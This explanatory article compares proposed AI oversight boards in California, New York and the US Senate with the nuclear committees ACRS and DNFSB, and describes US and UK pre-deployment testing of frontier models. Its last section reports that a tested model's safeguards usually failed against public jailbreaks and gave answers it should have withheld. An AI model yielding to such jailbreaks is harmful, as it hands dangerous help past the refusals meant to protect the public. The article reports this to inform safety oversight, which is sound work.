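# Proposed AI oversight bodies modeled on nuclear safety committees

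## The nuclear safety committees that serve as the model

The proposed AI oversight bodies would be permanent boards with named seats that review the safety of advanced artificial intelligence from outside the companies that build it. They are modeled on two American nuclear safety bodies. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) makes safety recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the sites where the United States makes and maintains its nuclear weapons. Since 2024, legislators in California and the US Senate have drafted proposals for similar AI boards, and governments have given or offered related roles to public testing institutes and private verifiers.

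Both nuclear bodies address the same problem. The people who build a dangerous plant know more about it than anyone else, but they also lose the most when someone finds a fault, because a fault means delay, redesign or cancellation. Those who license the plant can come to share their interest in not finding faults. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. By 1974 its regulatory programmes had drawn so much criticism that Congress abolished it. According to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies. Separating them solves only part of the problem. Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, point out that the NRC's own technical staff might prefer that ACRS not examine their analysis. A committee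 that has no plant to finish and no earlier finding to defend has less reason to overlook faults.

In AI, the counterpart of the nuclear plant is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most bills define frontier models by the computing power used in training, the automated process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs are useful. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. The company that trains a frontier model is its developer. Its role is roughly that of the reactor builder, since it has the test results, the engineers and a release date to meet. In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the developer tries the model before release, for example to find out whether it will help a user break into computer networks.

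### Five kinds of oversight body

The word "oversight" covers at least five jobs, including advising, regulating and testing. An adviser, such as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), gives expert opinions to a decision-maker, who may reject them. A regulator writes binding rules, grants or refuses licences and punishes breaches, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does for commercial reactors. A tester runs the machine, or part of it, under controlled conditions and records what happens. The Energy Department did this for sodium-cooled reactors at two experimental plants, EBR-II and the Fast Flux Test Facility. Oklo, which is designing a sodium-cooled reactor, now bases part of its safety argument on what those plants demonstrated, according to the ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025).

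An auditor compares an organisation's records and conduct with a standard, usually without examining the machine itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has audited DNFSB itself. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) found that the Board had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations from earlier reviews of its management. An accident investigator starts after something has gone wrong, works out the causes and recommends changes. The National Transportation Safety Board does this for aircraft crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration sets the rules for airlines and manufacturers.

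These jobs are easy to confuse because the same experts could do any of them, but only a regulator can forbid anything. A bad test result or audit doesn't stop anything until someone with legal authority acts on it. An auditor tends to take the standard as given, whereas an adviser may argue that the standard itself is wrong. Congress expressly asked ACRS for its opinion on standards. A single body can do more than one job. DNFSB mainly advises, but it also investigates events at defense sites that have harmed or might harm public health and safety.

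### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The AEC set up the first version of the committee, the Reactor Safeguards Committee, in June 1947, with the physicist Edward Teller as chair. Teller later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop." In late 1950 the AEC added a second panel, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems, to judge sites by factors such as nearby population, property values and earthquake risk. The two panels' work often overlapped because the harm a reactor can do depends partly on its location. The AEC merged them under the present name in July 1953, a date the NRC's *ACRS History* also gives.

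At that point the committee existed because the AEC wanted it, and the AEC had no duty to publish its reports. Congress changed both after a dispute in 1956, when the AEC approved a reactor in Michigan despite the committee's doubts and refused to release the committee's letter. Staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC recommended writing ACRS into law. Insurance companies and reactor vendors were unexpected allies. Bowen and colleagues recount that both testified that ACRS was good for safety, and that insurers saw its survival as integral to privately insuring the industry. The law passed on 2 September 1957. When Congress replaced the AEC in 1974, it moved ACRS intact to the new NRC.

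Two sections of the Atomic Energy Act set out what the committee does. Section 29 (*Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* in the U.S. Code) allows up to fifteen members. They review the safety studies and licence applications that the Commission refers to them, and advise it "with regard to the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on "the adequacy of proposed reactor safety standards." Section 29 alone would let the Commission choose which applications the committee saw, but Section 182b (*License applications* in the U.S. Code) requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. The committee's report becomes part of the application record and is public except for any classified information. Since 1962, the committee has reviewed changes to an existing permit or licence only when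 the Commission refers them.

The committee's members are part-time and may work no more than 130 days a year. In fiscal year 2023 the committee had 12 members and the equivalent of 23 full-time federal staff, and it cost $5.4 million. It held 10 full meetings and 47 subcommittee meetings that year and produced 22 reports. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee is independent of the agency's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, and most of its meetings are open to the public.

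The committee reviews applications differently from the NRC staff, who check them against the regulations. Dave Petti, the committee's vice chairman, described its approach to the commissioners in June 2026, in the NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026). Members start from the few functions that keep any reactor safe: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and keeping radioactive material inside. They ask how the design performs each one. Then they work upward from the parts, looking for new fuels, coolants, materials or valves that might interfere with those functions. Petti said this takes less time than a second compliance check would and catches different problems.

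Members also have to decide what not to review, especially since an executive order of May 2025 cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. The chairman, Gregory Halnon, told the commissioners that everyone on the committee used to read a document to decide whether it needed review. Now one member with the right expertise reads it and makes a recommendation to the rest. At the December 2025 meeting, the members agreed not to review a fuel-rod method from the supplier Framatome because it closely resembled methods already in use. They put off a decision on Oklo's design criteria for a reactor with a monitoring room instead of a conventional control room, until they knew more about the design.

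### One review, from application to permit

A reactor planned for the Clinch River site near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, went through the whole process in 2025 and 2026. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, applied in May 2025 for permission to build a BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. Water moves through its core by natural circulation. The NRC formally began its review in July.

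The committee started work on the application before the staff had finished. A subcommittee first met on it on 20 August 2025, and in November one member, Craig Harrington, circulated a draft list of what was new about the plant. The list included the tall reactor vessel that drives the circulation, the absence of the usual safety and relief valves, the steel composite containment, and the vendor's own method for arguing that the whole design is safe. Harrington advised starting with the method because the rest of the safety case depended on it. The other members had until 1 January to comment.

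On 29 December the NRC staff completed an advanced safety evaluation, the version the committee receives before the final one is published. The subcommittee met again on 7 April 2026. Much of the discussion that reached the final letter concerned the isolation condenser, a system that cools the reactor by transferring heat from steam to pools of water elsewhere in the building. Because the plant has no safety valves, this system must also relieve excess pressure. It has three parallel trains, and losing all three at once is very unlikely, but the committee pointed to Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, where an unexamined interaction helped disable the equivalent system. TVA told the subcommittee that its later application for an operating licence would describe how the plant copes if the whole system fails. It also described a physical interlock that prevents more than one train from closing off.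 TVA's preliminary safety report did not mention the interlock, and the company promised to include it in the final one.

The full committee took up the application on 3 and 4 June, after the NRC had given public notice in May. Halnon signed the resulting letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, on 20 June. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026) supported the permit and listed matters to settle before the plant may operate. Few natural-circulation boiling water reactors have run, so the members wanted tests to confirm that the flow stays stable, especially at startup and low power. They also wanted confirmation that the isolation condenser works as designed, and they did not settle TVA's claims about accidents beyond those the plant is designed to withstand. They told the NRC staff to work out how the vendor's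 safety method fits regulations written for older designs. The letter did not request a formal response.

When the committee does recommend changes, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they will change nothing, and the commissioners settle any remaining disagreement. The staff and the committee agreed on Clinch River, and the staff recommended the permit in their own evaluation, also issued in June (Nuclear News, *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation*, 2026). The NRC held a public hearing in Oak Ridge in August and issued the permit in September, after 14 months and four months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026).

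There is no sign that the committee changed whether or when TVA got its permit. It did obtain promises from the applicant on the public record and a list of open points to return to when TVA applies to operate the plant. Halnon had told the commissioners the day after the June meeting, "We are not a gate that you have to go through." Halnon was right that the committee cannot stop an applicant, but every applicant for a commercial reactor does have to go through its review.

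The committee had more effect in older cases. Bowen and colleagues describe its 1959 review of an unusual reactor at Piqua, where it would not call the project safe without a stronger containment and the applicant agreed to build one. In 1964, its concerns about accidents that eject a control rod from the core led to design changes in large reactors generally. In 2020, it judged NuScale's small reactor acceptable but flagged several unresolved risks, including the possibility that diluted coolant might restart the nuclear reaction. NuScale's next version dealt with those risks. The committee reported that the NRC had fully adopted, or would fully adopt, about 85 percent of its recommendations from fiscal year 2023 and would partly adopt the rest.

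This evidence comes from a source sympathetic to the committee. Richard Meserve, one of the paper's three authors, is a former chairman of the NRC, the paper draws on interviews with current and former committee members, and the 85 percent is the committee's own count. A high rate of adoption could also mean that the committee asks for little. In six reviews of early site permits, which approve a location before anyone applies to build, it recommended action only once, for Grand Gulf, on the Mississippi. The members wanted the staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions in transport accidents on the river, and the staff asked the applicant for more analysis.

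The time and money spent on committee review are easier to measure, though not completely. For eight combined licences, which cover both construction and operation, an average of 2.5 months passed between the staff's advanced evaluation and the committee's report, out of an average total of 85 months. For two recent construction permits, the same step took 10 and 13 percent of a much shorter process. Bowen and colleagues put the average cost of a report at between $183,000 and $245,000. That excludes the time applicants and NRC staff spend preparing for the committee, which may cost as much or more.

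### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

ACRS advises a regulator that is independent of the plants it licenses, but the nation's nuclear weapons sites have no such regulator. The U.S. Code's *Mission and functions of Board* describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the Energy Department's defense nuclear facilities. The Secretary is therefore responsible both for delivering plutonium parts on time and for deciding whether the building where they are made is safe enough.

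During the Cold War the department put production ahead of safety. GAO takes this account from Offenhauer (2009), *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a history that the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the Board, so it is not fully independent. As the Cold War waned, and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, lawmakers came to doubt that the department could keep its sites safe without outside scrutiny. According to DNFSB's *Our Mission and History*, Congress created the Board in September 1988 in response to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. Congress left both roles with the Secretary and created the Board to watch how the Secretary performed them.

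The Board has five seats, but by August 2025 it had too few members for a quorum. It has a staff of about 110, roughly two-thirds of them in technical positions. It oversees about 100 facilities at 10 active sites, from design through decommissioning. Work at these sites includes handling plutonium, storing radioactive waste and testing explosives. The Board stations resident inspectors and other technical staff at five of the sites: Hanford in Washington, Los Alamos in New Mexico, Pantex in Texas, Savannah River in South Carolina and the Oak Ridge complex in Tennessee. Congress told the department to give the Board prompt and unfettered access to facilities, people and information, and the two agencies have clashed over this right.

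A concern can pass through several stages before it becomes a formal recommendation. It often begins with an inspector, who records events on site in a weekly report to the Board. Engineers write monthly reports on the five sites without resident inspectors, and the Board publishes both kinds. If the technical staff find something more serious, the Board may send the department a letter with a technical report attached, and can require an answer. In fiscal year 2024, it sent 20 such letters and required an answer to 10 of them. One concerned a plutonium plant planned for Savannah River. The plant's designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation. The Board noted that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption, and asked for a written report and a briefing.

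A formal recommendation is a more serious step, and the U.S. Code ties it to what the Board considers necessary for "adequate protection of public health and safety." The members must assess the risk where they have enough data and consider whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the Board sends the Secretary a draft for comment at least 30 days before the final version. The Board then publishes the recommendation and invites public comment. The Secretary must reply in writing, within deadlines, and the Board reports each year to committees of Congress on its recommendations and any unresolved safety problems.

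As of September 2025, the Board's latest recommendation dated from January 2024 and concerned the movement of radioactive materials within Los Alamos. The department requires its contractors to work out what transport accidents could happen and how to prevent them or limit the harm. The Board found that Los Alamos was not analysing accidents such as a truck going off a steep cliff, and that the site's transport safety document lacked adequate controls. It asked the department to correct the document and to strengthen the department's own rules for transport within sites. The Board sent 20 letters and issued one recommendation in the same year, so it evidently works mostly by correspondence and keeps the formal procedure for faults that reach beyond one building.

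DNFSB cannot write rules for the department or fine it, and its objections are not allowed to delay construction of a new department facility. Its advantage over ACRS is that its inspectors are on site while the work goes on, and can notice when practice drifts from what the documents describe. ACRS does its best-known work on paper, before a plant exists, and sees a design again when the owner applies for the next licence.

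### Four questions for any such body

How much an outside body can achieve, whether it reviews reactors or frontier models, depends largely on the answers to four questions:

- Who sits on it? Members who owe their seats, or their next job, to the organisation under review have a reason to go easy on it.
- What may it see? If ACRS had relied only on TVA's preliminary safety report, it would not have known about the interlock at Clinch River.
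- What may it publish? An agency can shelve a finding that nobody else has read, as the AEC tried to do in 1956.
- What follows from its findings? The answer can be nothing at all, a written reply by a fixed date, or an order to stop.

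## Boards for AI safety proposed in legislation

Lawmakers in California, New York and the US Senate have tried at least six times since 2024 to create a public body to oversee frontier models. None of these attempts has produced a board or commission so far. The only body written into law is an office inside an existing New York department.

| Body | Bill | Main backers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
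| Board of Frontier Models | California SB 1047 | Scott Wiener | The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 |
| AI Safety Review Office | US Senate S.5616 | Mitt Romney and four others | The bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Oversight office | New York RAISE Act | Andrew Gounardes, Alex Bores | The governor signed the act in December 2025 |
| AI Standards and Safety Commission | California SB 813 | Jerry McNerney | Lawmakers cut the commission in August 2026, and the bill became law without it |
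| AI Risk Board | US Senate S.5061 | Mark Warner | The bill went to committee in July 2026 |
| AI Safety Board | Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 | Mark Warner, Brian Schatz, Andy Kim | One senator's objection blocked passage in September 2026 |

The comparison with the nuclear committees comes from outside these bills. Neither ACRS nor DNFSB appears in SB 1047, in SB 813 as signed, or in the Senate provisions that would create the Safety Review Office and the Risk Board. SB 1047 and S.5616 mention nuclear matters only because a model might help someone build a weapon. Any resemblance between the proposed bodies and the nuclear committees is therefore in their design, and it is closer for some bodies than for others.

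### California's Board of Frontier Models

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047, and three outside groups promoted it as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model and, before releasing it, assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Several trade associations opposed the bill, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet.

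The argument for outside oversight was close to the one behind the nuclear committees. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, opened with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' own governance would not fix this.

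In early June the bill assigned oversight to a Frontier Model Division, a staff office in the state's Government Operations Agency. Developers would have sent the Division their safety protocols and yearly certificates of compliance, and reported any safety incident to it within 72 hours. The Division would have accredited auditors, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and published anonymised safety reports. It would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits under the act and described the kinds of AI incident likely to amount to a state of emergency.

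The committee's amendments put the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. At that stage, the bill still gave the Division nearly all the work and had the Board supervise it. Any other duties for the Board were unsettled, and Wiener promised to keep working with the committee on the Board's structure and responsibilities.

When the legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August, the Division had gone. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) placed a nine-member Board in the Government Operations Agency and gave it one specific task, which was to approve or reject what the Agency wrote. The Agency had to produce three things by 1 January 2027, and again every year after that:

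- regulations updating the amount of computing power that brings a model under the act, both for new models and for existing ones that a company has trained further;
- binding rules for the auditors whom developers would have to hire each year;
- guidance on how to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm.

None of them could take effect without the Board's approval. Incident reports and compliance statements now went to the Attorney General, and the state no longer accredited auditors.

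Over the summer, the proposed Board of Frontier Models lost most of its contact with developers but gained a veto over the Agency's rules. It would have had no part in reviewing individual models. Both the veto and the lack of individual reviews would have set it apart from ACRS.

The Board's veto would have mattered more for audits than for the definition of a covered model. Without a new regulation, the threshold of 10^26 operations would have stayed in force. Audits, however, were to begin in January 2026, up to a year before the Agency's deadline for the auditing rules. Auditors might have worked without state rules during that time, and for longer if the Board had rejected the Agency's draft.

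### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page on a later bill, reproduces a committee analysis that includes part of his veto message. Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the risks it poses. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also thought the bill might curtail useful innovation. He objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system.

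The Board could not have resolved the main objection, though none of these objections were about the Board. Its yearly review covered only the amount of computing power. The statute itself set the $100 million minimum (and a lower minimum of $10 million for further training of an existing model), so the Board could not have brought a cheap but dangerous new model under the act. In June the Assembly committee had presented the $100 million minimum as a reassurance to smaller companies and stressed that only the legislature could change it, but Newsom held the same feature against the bill.

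His point about high-risk settings is less convincing. A model can help someone make a biological weapon through an ordinary chat window, even if the developer never sold it to a laboratory or a power company. For such harms, what the model can do seems a better guide than where a customer has installed it.

Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. He was objecting to the loss of the whole bill, and neither side gave much attention to whether a standing board was the right way to keep the rules up to date.

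### SB 53 and New York's office

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* describes it as a more limited version of the vetoed bill. SB 53 does not create a Board of Frontier Models. Developers send their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek civil penalties. According to Governor Newsom's office (2025), the California Department of Technology recommends updates to the law every year, taking account of technological developments and international standards.

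That yearly recommendation is a much weaker version of the Board's task. Under SB 1047, the Agency and the Board together could have changed the computing threshold, but the Department of Technology can only propose a change, which lawmakers may ignore. Newsom's stated reasons for the 2024 veto don't explain why the Board was left out, since they concerned which models the law should cover. A board might have been more useful under a narrower law that he was willing to sign, because someone still has to notice when the definitions go out of date.

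New York created an AI oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office was among the changes Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed on before she signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in December 2025. The office is to assess large frontier developers and report each year. It is a poor match for ACRS because a regulator's own staff would do the work and no separate committee would check it.

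### The commission for AI auditors

California's next attempt at a standing body was SB 813, a bill originally about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. By spring 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, was using it to propose that the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models as safe. The plan came from Fathom, the bill's outside sponsor. Certification would have given a model's developer, and others who used the model, near-total protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage.

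The protection from lawsuits drew most of the criticism. The committee analysis on the CalMatters page contrasted the plan with SB 1047, which had set a minimum for all large developers. It argued that SB 813 was "outsourcing the critical role of government oversight" and would reward companies for doing just enough to keep their certificates. It also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. McNerney first weakened the protection, so that certification would create only a presumption of reasonable care, and later dropped it.

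The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a public body added to the bill in January 2026, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which the Government Operations Agency would establish. The commission would choose the private assessors, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), and provide technical expertise to other state agencies. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

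By June, McNerney had moved the commission to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, a consumer-protection agency about to open under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The commission's main task had also changed. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that would write standards for AI auditors to use. Each would be either a "minimum compliance standard", covering whether a system or model met the requirements of California law, or an "advanced safety standard", covering whether it went substantially further and followed the best emerging practice. The commission would have had to review its standards at least once a year.

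The commission would also have set criteria for which auditors could become IVOs and procedures for suspending auditors from a state register, for example over conflicts of interest or false statements in a report. The register was part of a companion bill, AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. If another bill, AB 1709, created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, that body would do the work instead of a new commission.

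#### Why auditors needed standards

California had tried several times to require independent audits of AI but had never enacted such a requirement. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but the final law did not. The Assembly committee found a possible explanation in a letter about AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and argued that auditors had no agreed procedures and no professional rules holding them accountable for misconduct. A company or court would have no fixed standard for judging an auditor's report.

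SB 315, which Illinois lawmakers passed earlier in 2026, had the same weakness. It requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but if the trade associations were right about AI, an auditor would have to decide what the phrase means while working for the company under audit.

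McNerney's commission was meant to fill that gap, but the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless he changed it. The Chamber argued in part that no seven people could judge technical standards for AI systems in hospitals, banks, cars and many other places. Established standards organisations do this kind of work with thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber also found it unclear whether the standards would be only advice or would become rules in practice, without the public notice and court review that normally apply to state regulations.

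The objection about expertise is serious. A seven-member commission would have been smaller than ACRS was in 2023 and would have covered a far wider field. The objection would have been weaker against a commission for frontier models alone, since a handful of companies build them and the main dangers are fairly well known. The uncertainty about legal force was probably easier to fix. The committee suggested adding staff or expert working groups, and adopting the standards through the state's ordinary rulemaking procedure.

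The commission had broader support than its exact design did. The Little Hoover Commission, a state body that reviews how California's government works, backed it by citing its own 2024 recommendation for an AI Council, though that council would have overseen the government's own use of AI. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to choose some of the proposed commission's members, and McNerney agreed to two such seats.

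The committee's analysis cited accounting and aviation as precedents. One seat on the commission would have gone to the president of the California Board of Accountancy or a deputy. The analysis also included a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei wanted compulsory tests and audits, with power to block the release of a model that failed them. The commission proposed in SB 813 would have had no power to block a release, and failure to meet one of its standards would not by itself have made a company liable.

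#### How the commission disappeared

The commission was still in the bill on 13 August 2026. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) records a recommendation to pass SB 813 without its "contingency language", evidently the clause that made the bill depend on AB 1405, and to send it to the Rules Committee. Lawmakers had cut the commission by 30 August, when the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 37 to 0. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

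The signed text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work back to the Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to draw up the application process and criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending them. The Agency must consult outside experts through working groups and consider existing standards. This is close to what the Chamber wanted, but that doesn't prove the Chamber caused the change.

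The state's task also became smaller. The commission would have written its own safety standards, whereas the Agency decides who is fit to assess AI systems, and each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it wants to use. If two IVOs judge the same model by different measures, the law provides no state standard for choosing between them. Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework "voluntary". McNerney presented the law as carrying out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel on AI, which had favoured independent evaluation.

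### The Safety Review Office in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a new under secretary. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill, S.5616, on 19 December 2024. His cosponsors were Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The bill's findings refer to testimony at a 2023 Senate hearing that the government might lack the legal authority to deal with extreme risks from frontier models.

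The Office would have had more duties than any of the boards. It would have covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and its staff could not have demanded tests for anything else. They would have written standards for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would also have set rules for sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing, including a requirement to check the identity of foreign customers.

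The bill's main requirement was a test that every developer would run before releasing a covered model. To design it, the under secretary would estimate how far a person could get towards creating one of these threats without the model, which the bill calls the baseline risk. The test would check for any increase over that baseline. A model that corrected a user's mistakes at a difficult step might add far more risk than one that only repeated what a library already offers. Developers would submit their results, and the Office could open a review, ask for more material and, if the remaining risk was too high, forbid release.

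This made the Office a regulator in the same sense as the NRC. No group of outside experts would have checked its judgment, but a company that disagreed could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill also had the Energy Department and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, work with the Office and lend it staff because of their knowledge of weapons. The bill's list of agencies did not include the NRC or DNFSB.

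S.5616 used the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, but without the $100 million minimum. The Commerce Secretary would have advised Congress on changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Romney introduced it. The bill lapsed fifteen days later, when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, the day Romney retired from the Senate. That period, which included Christmas, was too short to test how much support the idea had.

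### Warner's two boards

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced S.5061 on 21 July 2026. He announced it in a Senate speech as part of a wider programme on data centres, competition and jobs (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). The bill would require government testing of the most advanced models and create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (2026).

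The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would establish an AI Risk Board of officials and outside experts in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. The board would not test models. Developers would give the model itself to the National Security Agency 21 days before release, NIST would keep a public register of frontier models, and the Attorney General would enforce the rules.

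The Risk Board would develop a process for evaluating models to determine which capabilities amount to "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It would also write best practices for developers, including a standard format for model cards, the documents in which companies describe their models' technical details, and advice on cybersecurity. The Board would suggest ways to measure the risk from a company's employees, and recommend how much money and what other resources developers should put into safety research. It would have to revisit all this work periodically.

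The evaluation duty is important because the bill has no computing threshold. It defines a frontier model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, high levels of performance at dangerous tasks. The Risk Board would help interpret that definition, and so help determine which companies have to register their models and hand them over. The bill answers Newsom's 2024 objection more directly than SB 1047 or S.5616 did, since a small, cheap model could qualify.

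The bill leaves developers unsure which models they must register until the Board has done its work. NIST would have to open the register within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but the Board would have 120 days to hold its first meeting, so a developer might have to decide whether to register a model before the Board had discussed any tests. Companies could contest the need to register, but the bill doesn't make the Board's evaluations binding on the officials who would settle the dispute.

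The Risk Board's work would resemble ACRS's advice on safety standards. ACRS also reviewed Clinch River, but the bill would not require the Board to do a comparable review of any particular model or to comment on the National Security Agency's tests. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5061* (2026) shows no later step.

Warner also backed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would create an AI Safety Board. On 29 September he and fellow Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single objection defeats the request. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

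Nobody had to vote on the failed request, so it is weak evidence of how many senators would vote for an AI Safety Board. The sponsors could not, however, win over the chairman of the committee that also has S.5061. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the bills before then, Warner or another member will have to reintroduce them.

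## Government testing offices and licensed private verifiers

While the bills for AI boards stalled, government staff in the United States and Britain were already testing frontier models before release. Other proposals would make developers hire licensed private assessors or would station federal examiners inside the companies. All these arrangements put an outsider in direct contact with the models or the people who build them. Neither California's Board of Frontier Models nor Warner's AI Risk Board would have tested a model.

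### The American and British testing offices

Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Britain's, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and later CAISSI.

No statute created either office. The Commerce Department set up the American institute to carry out an executive order by President Joe Biden, and the office outlasted the order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The next administration can rename, redirect or close an office set up this way. ACRS was in the same position until Congress wrote it into law in 1957. The House Science Committee (2026) proposed a firmer basis in a June 2026 text of H.R. 9363, which would give the Commerce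 Secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST and would list the center's activities in law.

Developers give the offices access to their models voluntarily, and no law requires them to sign an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's agreements cover testing before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Next Web reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI were also taking part by June 2026.

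#### What a test consists of

A pre-deployment test usually combines several methods. Testers ask the model exam-style questions on subjects such as laboratory biology. They give it tasks to carry out by itself on an isolated computer, such as breaking into a practice system. Specialists also try to get it to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. The testers then compare the results with those of older models, because a score alone is weak evidence of whether a release would add to the danger.

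The two institutes published a joint test of this kind in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. In one American exercise, the model had to make other machine-learning models faster or more accurate. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement, and 100 percent meant the best that people had achieved. Claude averaged 57 percent, against 48 percent for the best comparison model. It solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model's 35 percent.

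The clearest finding was that the safeguards usually failed against publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. When American testers tried them, the model in most cases gave answers it should have withheld.

Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October, and the public saw them four weeks later. The institutes did not say whether Anthropic should have released it. ACRS, by contrast, expressly supported the Clinch River permit. The institutes measured what the model could do and left the judgement to the company. (Every model in that test is now far behind the best ones, so the scores are useful only as an example of the method.)

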